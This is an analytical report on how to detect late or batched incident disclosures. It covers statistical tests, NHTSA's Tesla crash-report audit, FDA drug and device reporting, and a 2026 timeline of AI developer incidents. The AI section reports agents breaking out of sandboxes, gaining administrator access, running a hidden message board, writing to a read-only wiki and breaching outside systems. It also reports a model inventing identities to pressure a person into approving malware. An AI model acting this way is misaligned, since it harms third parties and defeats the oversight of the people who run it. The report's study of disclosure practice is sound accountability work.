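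The tests also miss incidents that the developer never discloses, because those incidents have no disclosure dates to analyse. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

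### False positives and missed batches

Running several tests raises the chance of a false positive. If an analyst runs five independent tests at the 5% level on a developer that did nothing unusual, the chance of at least one positive result is 23%. Analysts often run more than five tests, since each type of event, such as Fridays, launches, share offerings and rivals' disclosures, needs its own calendar and therefore its own test. An analyst who applies one test to 20 developers that did nothing unusual should also expect about one positive result.

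The simplest way to correct for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, a p-value has to be 0.01 or lower to be significant. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next with 0.05/4 = 0.0125, the next with 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. If the p-values are 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm.

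Phipson and Smyth show why p-values of zero are especially dangerous when researchers run many tests. Suppose researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and report each p-value as b/m, the fraction of shuffles with a result at least as extreme as the observed one. About 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if none of them has any effect. No correction for multiple testing can remove these results, because zero is below every threshold.

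It's harder to correct for a test that the analyst chose after seeing the data. The 1 in 676 figure applies to a developer with only three disclosures. If the developer had made ten disclosures in the same 26 weeks, the probability that some week would contain at least three would be about 14%. The figure also counts only clusters that fall within a calendar week. If the analyst would have counted a cluster in any seven-day period, the probability for three disclosures rises to about 1 in 231.

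An analyst who notices a pattern in past disclosures can test it on later ones. For example, if a developer's 2026 announcements seem to cluster on Fridays, the analyst can publish a prediction and check it against the 2027 announcements. This is slow, but the analyst doesn't have to guess how many other patterns would have seemed equally suspicious.

Duplicate records produce false groups too. If a database contains every disclosure twice, each monthly count doubles. The variance quadruples and the mean doubles, so the index of dispersion doubles. With 12 monthly counts, an index of 1 becomes 2, and an ordinary record appears significant at the 5% level. Shuffling the lags doesn't help, because the two copies share a disclosure date in the real data but usually get different lags in the shuffles.

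With few incidents, the more likely error is missing real batching. Suppose a developer releases six incidents in a year as three pairs, each in a different month. Every disclosure is part of a batch, but the index is only 1.64, and six independent disclosures would produce an index at least that high about 12% of the time. Exact dates help a great deal. If each pair came out on a single day, the probability of six independent disclosures forming three such pairs would be about one in a million, even if the developer publishes only on 250 working days a year.

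A permutation test needs a minimum number of incidents to reach a given significance level. Three incidents can be shuffled in only six ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. With four incidents the minimum is 1/24, or 4.2%, and with five it is 1/120, or 0.8%, so a test at the 1% level needs at least five. If an analyst finds no significant result with fewer incidents, the developer may still have batched all of them.

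### The order of the tests

The analyst should first run the tests that need the fewest assumptions, then use the results to decide which other tests are worth running.

1. **Prepare the data.** Merge duplicate records, note when the data were collected, and remove placeholder dates such as 1 January. Then write down the tests, the time periods and the significance level before looking for patterns.
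2. **Calculate the index of dispersion** for disclosure dates, then for detection and occurrence dates. If only the disclosure dates are grouped, batching becomes more likely. With fewer than about ten disclosures, continue even if the index is close to 1, because it could easily have missed a batch.
3. **Shuffle the lags**, first from occurrence to disclosure and then from detection to disclosure. If the grouping disappears in the second version, a retrospective review is probably the explanation. If there are no detection dates, stop here and conclude only that something linked the disclosures.
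4. **Draw the staircase** for each group that remains. Estimate how long the oldest incident waited after it could have been ready, and ask the developer what happened during that time.
5. **Check for bunching before a deadline** if a law sets one and there are enough reports. Compare the detection dates with outside records before trusting any short lag that starts from them.
6. **Compare the dates with Fridays, launches, share offerings and rivals' disclosures last.** By then, the analyst knows which incidents belong to the same announcement and can count each announcement once. There are so many possible calendars that a match found at this stage should count only as a prediction about the developer's next disclosures.

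## Late and batched reports found in crash, drug and device data

Carmakers, drug companies and medical device makers must tell US regulators about certain accidents and injuries involving their products. These reports are frequent and dated, so officials and researchers have been able to find many that were late, including some that arrived in batches. Tesla is the closest parallel to an AI developer because its software steers its cars and sends the company data about crashes.

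### Tesla's late crash reports

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, issued Standing General Order 2021-01. It requires companies to report certain crashes that happen during or shortly after the use of an automated driving system or a driver-assistance system. An automated driving system does all the driving under some conditions. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes but needs a driver to supervise it.

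The order originally gave companies one day to report serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or set off an airbag. The day starts when the company receives notice of the crash, so a company that learns of a crash three months after it happened can still report it on time.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened audit AQ25002 because Tesla had submitted numerous reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier (NHTSA, 2025). Most of these reports were due within one or five days after Tesla received notice of the crash. Tesla sent many of them in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. It told NHTSA that a data collection problem, which it said it had since fixed, had affected the timing. *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that NHTSA wanted to establish the cause and extent of any delays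 and what Tesla had done about them.

NHTSA could find the delays by comparing each crash date with the date it received the report. It apparently needed no outside tip, since its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists no complaints from car owners as a basis for the audit.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, lists the reference numbers of 123 potentially late reports. NHTSA probably numbers reports in the order it receives them, so reports with neighbouring numbers probably arrived close together. Of the 123 numbers, 89 are consecutive with at least one other on the list, including an unbroken run from 9709 to 9715. More than half (65) fall between 9686 and 10160, which is only 9% of the range from lowest to highest. This fits NHTSA's description of a large batch, but it's weak evidence by itself, because a company that does its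 paperwork once a week would also produce short runs.

### What NHTSA asked

NHTSA's first question to Tesla, in its letter of 25 September 2025, was when the company first received notice of each crash, because the reporting deadlines run from then. Some reports listed the source of that notice as an "Internal Data Process Review". For these, NHTSA asked what each employee involved had done to discover the crash and when the first of them learned of it.

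In the letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every relevant system outage since August 2021, identify the reports each outage affected, and say whether it had submitted those reports in batches. It also asked about faulty communication modules in the cars. With the answers, NHTSA could test Tesla's explanation one crash at a time. For example, if a crash happened in March, during an outage that lasted until June, and Tesla reported it the day after the data came through, the outage would explain the whole delay. If Tesla reported the crash in September, it would still have to explain the three months after the outage ended. A late report that matched no outage or faulty module would need a different explanation.

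On 10 October, NHTSA sent a revised letter that extended Tesla's deadline to respond from 6 to 21 November. It asked Tesla to explain eight source categories that appeared in the late reports, including "Employee Verbal Notification" and "Data Privacy Request". If an employee told a colleague about a crash, a failed data connection may explain why Tesla's software missed it, but would not explain a delay in reporting after that conversation.

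According to the October letter, NHTSA understood that Tesla had realised some of its data sources were not identifying crashes as intended, and had then begun to process the "older data". A retrospective review like this could produce a batch of old crash reports without any deferral. But it would fully explain the batch only if Tesla started the review soon after it noticed the fault and reported the crashes as it found them. NHTSA asked whether the review was finished. The letters don't give the date on which Tesla noticed the fault, which is probably the most important date in the case.

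NHTSA was also looking for crashes that Tesla had never reported. In September, it asked for a list of reportable crashes that Tesla knew about from consumer claims but had left out of its reports. In its October letter, NHTSA dropped this request and instead asked how Tesla treats complaints and lawsuits that Tesla's own data don't support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a particular crash that killed four people. According to the headline of a news article cited in the letter, Tesla blamed that crash on a drunk driver.

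These documents contain questions and suspicions, not findings. They show that Tesla reported many crashes months after they happened, but not that it missed its deadline for any particular crash, let alone deliberately.

If NHTSA did find violations, a long delay might cost a company little more than a short one. According to Claims Journal, the penalty for breaking the order's reporting rules is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. If NHTSA treated all 123 reports as one related series of violations and charged the full daily amount, the total would reach the maximum after 41 days, and further delay would not increase the fine.

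### How the 2025 amendment changed the data

A few months before the audit, NHTSA loosened the order with an amendment, effective June 2025, that gives companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. The extra four days matter little to an analyst looking for reports that are months late, but they give a company more choice over which day it reports.

The amendment also narrowed what companies have to report. A driver-assistance crash no longer qualifies merely because the car was towed. Companies report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly, and now only if the crash caused more than $1,000 of property damage. An analyst comparing totals before and after June 2025 could mistake the effect of these changes for safer cars or more concealment.

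Monthly reports are batched by design, so an analyst should separate them from reports with short deadlines before testing for grouped dates. A monthly schedule can't explain most of Tesla's late reports, because those were due within one or five days.

### Late reports of harm from drugs

NHTSA's audit covers one company and about a hundred reports. Medicine has much larger datasets. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of adverse events, which are harms that follow the use of a drug or device, whether or not the product caused them. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 85% of drug reports go to the manufacturer first, so the FDA depends on companies to pass them on.

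A drug company must forward a report within 15 calendar days of receiving it if the event was serious and unexpected. Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015) explains that serious events include deaths, hospital stays and birth defects, and that an event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it.

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, checked how well companies kept to this limit. According to ECRI's *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Drug Events Not Timely Reported* (2015), they used a decade of FDA data and counted the days between when the manufacturer received each report and when the FDA did. Of more than 1.6 million reports, 160,383 (about 10%) took longer than 15 days.

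Companies were slower to report deaths. According to The Rheumatologist, they reported 88% of cases in which the patient died on time, compared with about 91% of the rest. The gap could mean that companies hide their worst news or that deaths take longer to check. Ma and colleagues acknowledged the second possibility in a passage quoted by Medical Xpress (2015), and added that the rules give companies no discretion to take extra time. Their data can show that a company broke the 15-day rule, but not what its staff did during those days.

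The study did not determine whether a few companies were responsible for most of the delays. The Star Tribune mentioned this as a question for further research and reported that Karaca-Mandic planned to examine medical devices next.

### Late reports of harm from devices

Ten years later, she and four colleagues published that study, *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025), using MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one, and five working days for certain high-risk events. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, which compares five regulators, gives shorter limits for deaths elsewhere, with 10 days in the European Union and Canada and 24 hours in China. A device report that is late in the United States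 would therefore usually be even later by other countries' standards.

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) gives the full counts from a study of every initial report the FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. The researchers measured the time from the date the manufacturer said it was notified to the date the FDA received the report.

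| Time from notification of the manufacturer to receipt by the FDA | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group began its announcement by saying that companies failed to submit over 1.2 million reports by the deadline. That figure includes reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. There were 600,497 reports known to be late, or 13.5% of the total. If the undated reports were late as often as the dated ones, the share would be 16%, and if all of them were late, it would be 29%. In the paper itself, Everhart and colleagues conclude more carefully that nearly a third of reports were "not demonstrably submitted" within the deadline.

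Undated reports may not resemble dated ones. Some dates may be missing through carelessness, but a company that has missed a deadline also has a reason to leave the date blank. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) mentions negative reporting times, where the dates imply that the FDA received a report before the manufacturer heard of the event. Those look more like mistakes than concealment, since a company trying to appear punctual would presumably choose a more plausible date.

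The pattern by severity is the opposite of the one for drugs. Of the 13,587 reports of deaths, 1,004 (7.4%) were known to be late, compared with 12.8% of injury reports and 14.0% of malfunction reports. Device makers apparently reported deaths more promptly, although the missing dates could change these percentages. However, reports about riskier types of device were late more often. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class of devices and 6.9% for the lowest.

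If companies generally held back their most damaging news, reports of deaths would probably be late more often in both industries. Judging by the device figures, other causes seem at least as important, such as a backlog of routine malfunctions that nobody considers urgent.

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers submitted 54.8% of the late device reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). A company that sells more devices will submit more reports of every kind, so these shares don't show that the three were the least punctual. But with so many of the late reports coming from so few companies, a change of procedure at one of them can shift the figures for the whole industry.

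### Sudden batches of device reports

Schneider writes that manufacturers often released late reports in "large batches". A single glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 late reports, or 7% of all those in the study. Its manufacturer had steadily submitted on-time reports, then sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device.

The reporting times in this case are measured from the manufacturer's own notification dates, so late detection is not a good explanation. By those dates, the company had heard of these events more than 30 days before it told the FDA. But it may have decided only later that it had to report them. Engineers investigating the fault that led to the recall could have realised that thousands of complaints they had treated as trivial were examples of it. Alternatively, the company could have understood the complaints all along and reported them when the recall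 was about to attract attention anyway. MAUDE doesn't include the dates on which the company decided the events were reportable, which would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

The pandemic fell in the middle of the study period and gave companies an innocent reason to batch some reports. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* describes 2,080 dental implant reports that one company apparently sent in bulk, citing FDA guidance that let short-staffed companies store certain reports during a pandemic and submit them later. An analyst unaware of the guidance could easily mistake the batch for concealment.

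In other cases, researchers can see a batch but can't explain it. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience Database for MAGnetic Expansion Control Spinal Rods* examined 1,016 reports about adjustable rods that surgeons implant in the spine. The FDA received 319 of them in 2020, including 132 in April. The other months averaged 17. The researchers mention the pandemic and two safety notices from around that time as possible causes, but say the reason is unknown. Most of the records had no event date, so they couldn't calculate how old the events in the April reports were.

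Everhart told Schneider that because so much late reporting comes in spikes, the FDA can't really intervene until after it happens. Before the spike, the regulator sees a normal flow of reports from a company that seems to be following the rules. For anyone monitoring AI developers, the most useful warning in the device study is probably that a company with a good record of prompt reports may still have others it hasn't filed.

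### When the FDA allowed batching

For two decades, the FDA let some device makers report in batches. Under its alternative summary reporting programme, which began in 1997, approved manufacturers sent a quarterly summary of events involving well-known problems instead of a separate report for each event. They still had to report deaths and unusual events individually.

The idea was reasonable, because if surgeons already knew that a certain device sometimes jammed, the FDA would learn little from the thousandth report of a jam, and its reviewers could spend the time on something new. But the summaries went into a separate database that the public couldn't search. A doctor who looked up a device in MAUDE saw only the individual reports and had no way to know that there were others.

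In March 2019, the news service Kaiser Health News reported that companies had sent at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 to the separate database rather than to MAUDE, the public one. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the separate database received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions. The public record therefore held less than 1% of that year's stapler reports. The FDA ended the programme a few months later and released its old records, which covered about 5.7 million incidents since 1999.

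This could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Manufacturers notified the regulator on schedule, at most a few months after detection, but disclosure came up to 20 years after notification. The missing reports had no public dates to test until they were released in 2019. The release added a very large batch to the data, which reflects the FDA's decision rather than the manufacturers' conduct.

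The FDA still accepts quarterly summaries of some malfunctions under a voluntary programme it set up in 2018. Each summary appears in MAUDE and states how many events it covers. This keeps most of the paperwork savings without hiding the total, provided users add up the events instead of counting the reports. The device study begins in September 2019, after the old programme ended, so the reports hidden under that programme don't distort the study's results.

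### What the dates could and could not prove

In the Tesla audit and both medical studies, the company supplied the earlier date and the regulator recorded the later one. A company can't change when the FDA or NHTSA received its report, but it can misstate when it learned of an event, a limitation BMJ Group notes for the device study. The late reports in the medical data are late even by the companies' own dates, so the real number of late reports could be higher.

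| Case | Dates that exposed the delay | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's crash reports | Crash, and submission to NHTSA | When Tesla had notice of each crash, and whether faulty data collection explains the whole delay |
| Drug reports | Receipt by the company, and receipt by the FDA | Whether companies spent the time checking reports or held them back |
| Device reports | Notification of the company, and receipt by the FDA | The same question, and why so many reports arrived together |
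| Device summaries before 2019 | None that the public could see | How many malfunctions doctors would have avoided if they had known the totals |

One likely reason companies gave a regulator dates that show they broke the law is that they had little to fear. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* quotes Rita Redberg, then chief editor of the journal that published the drug study, as saying that companies had faced no disciplinary action for late reports. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, urged the FDA to use its power to withdraw approval of the worst offenders' drugs.

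Stronger penalties would probably make some companies report sooner, but might lead others to falsify the date they learned of an event. A regulator that raises its fines should therefore also check more of these dates.

None of the research established intent. Everhart and colleagues wrote that the delays could come from companies knowingly withholding safety information, or from the time needed to verify events and gather details. They added that late reporting breaks the rules either way. A fixed deadline therefore lets a regulator act on a late report without proving a motive. The remedy still depends on the cause, because more staff would help a company that is overwhelmed by complaints but not one that is hiding a defect, which needs to be investigated.

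The editorial published with the device study recommended relying less on manufacturers. The FDA could look for harm in data from routine medical care, which exist whether or not the manufacturer reports anything. Everhart and colleagues similarly proposed recording each device's identification number in insurance claims and health records. They also suggested publishing a list of the companies with the most late reports.

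### How AI incidents differ

The most obvious difference is the number of events. Ma and colleagues could detect a gap of 3 percentage points between fatal and other cases because they had 1.6 million reports. An analyst would need about 1,600 serious AI incidents and 1,600 milder ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI's publication of six incidents together in September 2026 was a large release by the standards of AI developers. Even a developer that reported every serious incident late would not have enough of them for this kind of comparison.

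AI also has no settled definition of an incident. It's usually easy to agree on whether an airbag went off or a patient died. Disputes do arise over the definition in the crash order, as with NHTSA's question about complaints that Tesla's data don't support, but they are mostly about facts. With AI, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether there was anything to report, as with the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. Without an agreed definition, an outsider can't tell which events are missing from a developer's list, or when the time for reporting them should start.

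Someone outside the company also usually learns of a crash or medical injury first. A driver calls the police, or a doctor writes to the manufacturer, and either action creates a dated record that the company doesn't control. Many AI incidents, by contrast, are discovered only through the developer's own logs.

Extending existing reporting systems to AI might not solve this. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 MAUDE reports on devices that use AI and found that important fields were often blank, even though these devices had a regulator and a standard form that the law required to be filled in.

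NHTSA's questions to Tesla would be easier to apply to AI incidents than the statistics would. NHTSA asked when Tesla first had notice of each event, who noticed it, what they did next, and which faults in Tesla's systems could have caused the delay. An investigator with the power to demand documents could ask an AI developer the same questions about six incidents, and would have far fewer answers to check than NHTSA has for 123 crashes.

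## What the disclosures of AI developers in 2026 show

NHTSA's first question to Tesla was when the company had learned of each crash. Outsiders can tell, at least roughly, when developers learned of many of the AI incidents that became public between July and October 2026. The dates come from developers' own posts and from testing partners, governments and reporters.

In the table, "detected" also covers hearing about an incident from someone else.

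| Developer and case | Occurred | Detected | Told affected party | Became public | First to speak | Released together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents' message board and early break-outs | From 12 May | About 26 May | Not applicable | 26 August | OpenAI | Part of a longer report |
| OpenAI: German DseWiki | 24 May to 22 June | Unknown; 21 June at the earliest | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers | 1 |
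| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister | 1 |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face | 1 |
| OpenAI: two tests run by outsiders | One unknown, one from 25 July | 29 July and 3 August | By 4 August in one case | 4 August | OpenAI | 2 |
| OpenAI: six reports | Unknown | 25 May, 9 July, 9 August; others unknown | Unknown | 16 September | OpenAI | 6 |
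| OpenAI: US government sites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 September | OpenAI | Several sites |
| OpenAI: four more incidents | June | August or September for three | Unknown | October | OpenAI | 4 |
| Anthropic: three intrusions | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 |
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | August | Unknown | 9 September | Anthropic | 1 |
| Anthropic: unintended actions on websites | From May | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic, except for the Philadelphia tip | Four types of behaviour |
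| Google: Gemini | May | Late July | Unknown | 18 September | Wall Street Journal | 3 |
| Meta | Unknown | Probably late July | Unknown | 5 August | The Information | 1 |

Accounts differ on how the Meta case became public. The Associated Press chronology in Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Meta was confirming a story that the news site The Information had already published. The second account is more detailed and doesn't contradict the date, so the table credits The Information.

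The date in an incident database can be weeks late. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, combines Anthropic's first three intrusions in one record dated 1 September, 33 days after Anthropic disclosed them. The entry also mentions security changes that Anthropic announced at the end of August, so the monitor's software probably picked up news of those changes.

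### How one disclosure led to others

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, apparently without knowing whose agent it was. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by their own agents, and they connected it to the break-in the next day. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

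Two days later, Anthropic began searching transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, citing OpenAI's announcement as the reason. By 24 July it had found three intrusions into real organisations. On 27 July it contacted those organisations and Irregular, the security firm whose test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during one of its tests. Anthropic published on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August, and Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August.

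The model by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer predicts a cluster of disclosures like this after bad news from elsewhere, but the same cluster can form when a rival's incident prompts developers to search for incidents of their own. The detection dates all fall after 21 July, which suggests that searches produced this cluster.

The date of Anthropic's own search is known only from Anthropic's account. The dates of Irregular's warnings have better support. OpenAI (2026) gives the day it heard from Irregular, and according to a statement quoted in Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*, Irregular notified "all relevant labs" in late July. These dates would be wrong only if several companies had misstated the same week.

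### Four developers and one faulty test environment

Irregular's mistake makes it possible to compare developers fairly, because it caused similar incidents involving four of them, and all four learned of these within about a week. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described a test in which the fictional target shared its name with a real organisation. The internet connection had been left open, and the model attacked the real organisation.

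Anthropic published 6 days after it found its intrusions, and OpenAI published 6 days after Irregular's warning. If Irregular told Meta and Google between 27 and 31 July, Meta's case became public 5 to 9 days later and Google's did 49 to 53 days later.

The public learned that Gemini had hacked three companies during security tests four months after it happened, but for about half of that time Google didn't know either. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular informed Google in late July, which agrees with Irregular's statement. Google can therefore be blamed for a little over seven weeks of silence, whereas the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) said that it had kept the hacks quiet "for months".

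Time spent investigating is unlikely to explain those weeks, since the other developers needed only about a week. Time spent on repairs doesn't explain them either, because Irregular said in September that it had fixed all known problems weeks earlier. Google gave neither reason. It said it had chosen not to publish because the model had done no damage, and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find weaknesses and report them to the organisation. But companies that run bug bounties invite people to test their systems, and these three companies apparently had not.

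Google has a better argument for its silence. It says it informed the three companies and federal authorities, and Anthropic had already made Irregular's mistake public. If Google told the companies promptly, they could change their passwords without a public announcement. Its silence mostly harmed outsiders trying to judge how widespread the problem was. In August, they would have counted three affected developers instead of four.

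Google apparently had no plan to disclose the Gemini hacks later, so this was non-disclosure rather than deferral. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the hacks on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal's story. Meta also spoke only after a press report, but that report came so soon after Irregular's warning that nobody can tell what Meta would have done on its own.

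### What Anthropic's searches explain

Anthropic's first release disclosed three intrusions on 30 July. Anthropic had found all three in a search on 24 July, so each had a lag of 6 days from detection to disclosure. The permutation test therefore gives a p-value of 1, and the search fully explains why they were disclosed together. The release would look suspicious if judged by occurrence dates alone, because the earliest intrusion happened in April.

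The three intrusions came from six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. Staff could easily have missed them without a targeted search, but Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring and a more thorough review of transcripts or network logs could have revealed the problem sooner.

This conclusion assumes that nobody noticed anything before 23 July, when the search began. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic about this in a letter of 10 August, and again on 2 September because its reply had not addressed the question. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity in the tests, such as unexpected network traffic. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.

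These questions are close to the ones NHTSA asked Tesla, but an individual member of Congress can't fine a company for failing to answer. Anthropic's omission means the detection date still lacks outside support, though it isn't evidence that somebody knew. At OpenAI, one team noticed warning signs weeks before the leaders who needed to know about them did.

Anthropic's speed also made its disclosure incomplete. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the company said it had used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The agents missed some transcripts, including those of a January test in which Claude Opus 4.6 caused a fourth incident. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, which was reviewing the earlier intrusions.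 Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, at least 221 days after it happened but at most 39 days after staff detected it.

Anthropic has said only that it found the fourth incident in August, but the exact day matters. One of Casar's questions was whether the three known incidents were the only ones, and he complained that Anthropic's reply of 24 August did not fully answer it. If staff had found the fourth incident by then, the company left it out of its reply to a direct question. The company had no fourth incident to report when it replied if staff found it in the last week of August.

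The October release was more varied. NDTV Profit mentions agents that exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have, and got around restrictions on public data. A State Department spokesman said the agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. If Anthropic discovered every case in late September, about 11 days before publication, a single search would explain why these cases were disclosed together too. But only the Philadelphia tip has an exact detection date, and it's less obvious than in July that one search would find such different behaviours at once.

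On 23 October, Anthropic published what may look like another late disclosure, about an incident that summer. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented identities and used them to pressure a person into approving malware (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026).

The October account was probably a fuller description of something already partly public. OpenAI's post of 4 August describes a UK AISI test with 19 unauthorised events, 17 of which involved another lab's models. If those 17 events involved Mythos 5, an analyst who treated the October account as a new incident would overstate the disclosure delay by 80 days.

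Anthropic's regular risk reports can group incidents for a different reason, which is that they are published on a schedule. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* discusses a report that disclosed the missing filters along with another failure on the same platforms, which Anthropic had learned of from an outside tip in April. Anthropic had overlooked these platforms in its February risk report, and has since changed its assessment of that month's risk from "very low" to "low". The two failures seem to have come to light separately, so the publication schedule seems to explain why they were disclosed together.

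### The signs OpenAI saw before July

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in two days after its security alert. But the technical report it published on 26 August described earlier events that it had not mentioned in its July announcement.

From 12 May, agents left notes for one another in Artifactory, a tool OpenAI used to install software packages, and the notes developed into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the tool to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found other cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, another alert led staff to discover agents moving through OpenAI's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test could continue.

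Artifactory crashed on 4 July. The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the tool offline, told its maker about a vulnerability on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents had internet access again.

The events of May were arguably a separate control incident under the federal test, because agents had got past limits that OpenAI had set. That incident became public about 92 days after someone at OpenAI first noticed it. An analyst who recorded only the Hugging Face break-in would find a lag of just 2 days.

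OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. If so, most of the delay between detection and determination occurred because the news didn't reach people who could act on it. The explanation is believable, partly because it is unflattering. OpenAI also reported the vulnerability to Artifactory's maker within a day, which a company trying to hide the whole affair would have been unlikely to do.

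By 21 July, OpenAI knew that its agents' behaviour mattered, but it took another 36 days to describe the earlier events in full. In the meantime, it worked with outside investigators and published updates. On 28 July, for example, OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to add that the agents had accessed four accounts on other services during the same incident. The work with investigators and the updates make deliberate delay less likely, but they don't rule it out.

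OpenAI's August report was incomplete. Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, discovered in September that agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to probe the company's servers from 13 May. OpenAI replied that its report had included the 13 May event, but researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went further than OpenAI had described. An incident may therefore need one disclosure date for its existence and a later one for its full extent.

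### The German wiki and the Australian portal

DseWiki was a dormant German-language wiki for software developers. OpenAI's agents had permission only to read it, but they found a way to write to it and posted about 18,000 messages. Four researchers published their findings on 4 September and gave them to Reuters.

The wiki's records give some idea of when OpenAI found out. SiliconANGLE reports that visits from addresses on OpenAI's San Francisco network first appeared on 21 June, in a pattern that looked like a person browsing. The agents stopped editing the next day. The obvious explanation is that an employee found the messages and had the agents stopped, which would put detection 75 days before publication. It is also possible that the visitor didn't understand what was happening and the agents stopped because their task had ended, so 21 June is best treated as the earliest likely detection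 date.

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI's own explanation implies the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company had classed the episode as misalignment (behaviour that goes against what people intended), not as a security incident. If that was why it delayed disclosure, OpenAI had decided there was nothing to announce, rather than waiting for an investigation to finish.

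Three things count in OpenAI's favour. It denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation, and there is no public evidence that they did. The harm was closer to spam than to a break-in. A European Commission spokesperson said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times. He didn't say when it arrived, so OpenAI may have told a regulator before the researchers published. Still, a moderator had spent part of June deleting the agents' posts and would presumably have wanted to know where they came from.

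The Australian case is clearer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal held only aggregate data, and the government said nobody's personal information had been accessed. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

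OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting until its investigation was complete. In other cases, outsiders have to guess whether an earlier warning was possible, but here the company has confirmed that it was, which is enough to show that it deferred the notification. The apology doesn't show why OpenAI waited, and it is consistent with a habit of finishing investigations before telling anyone.

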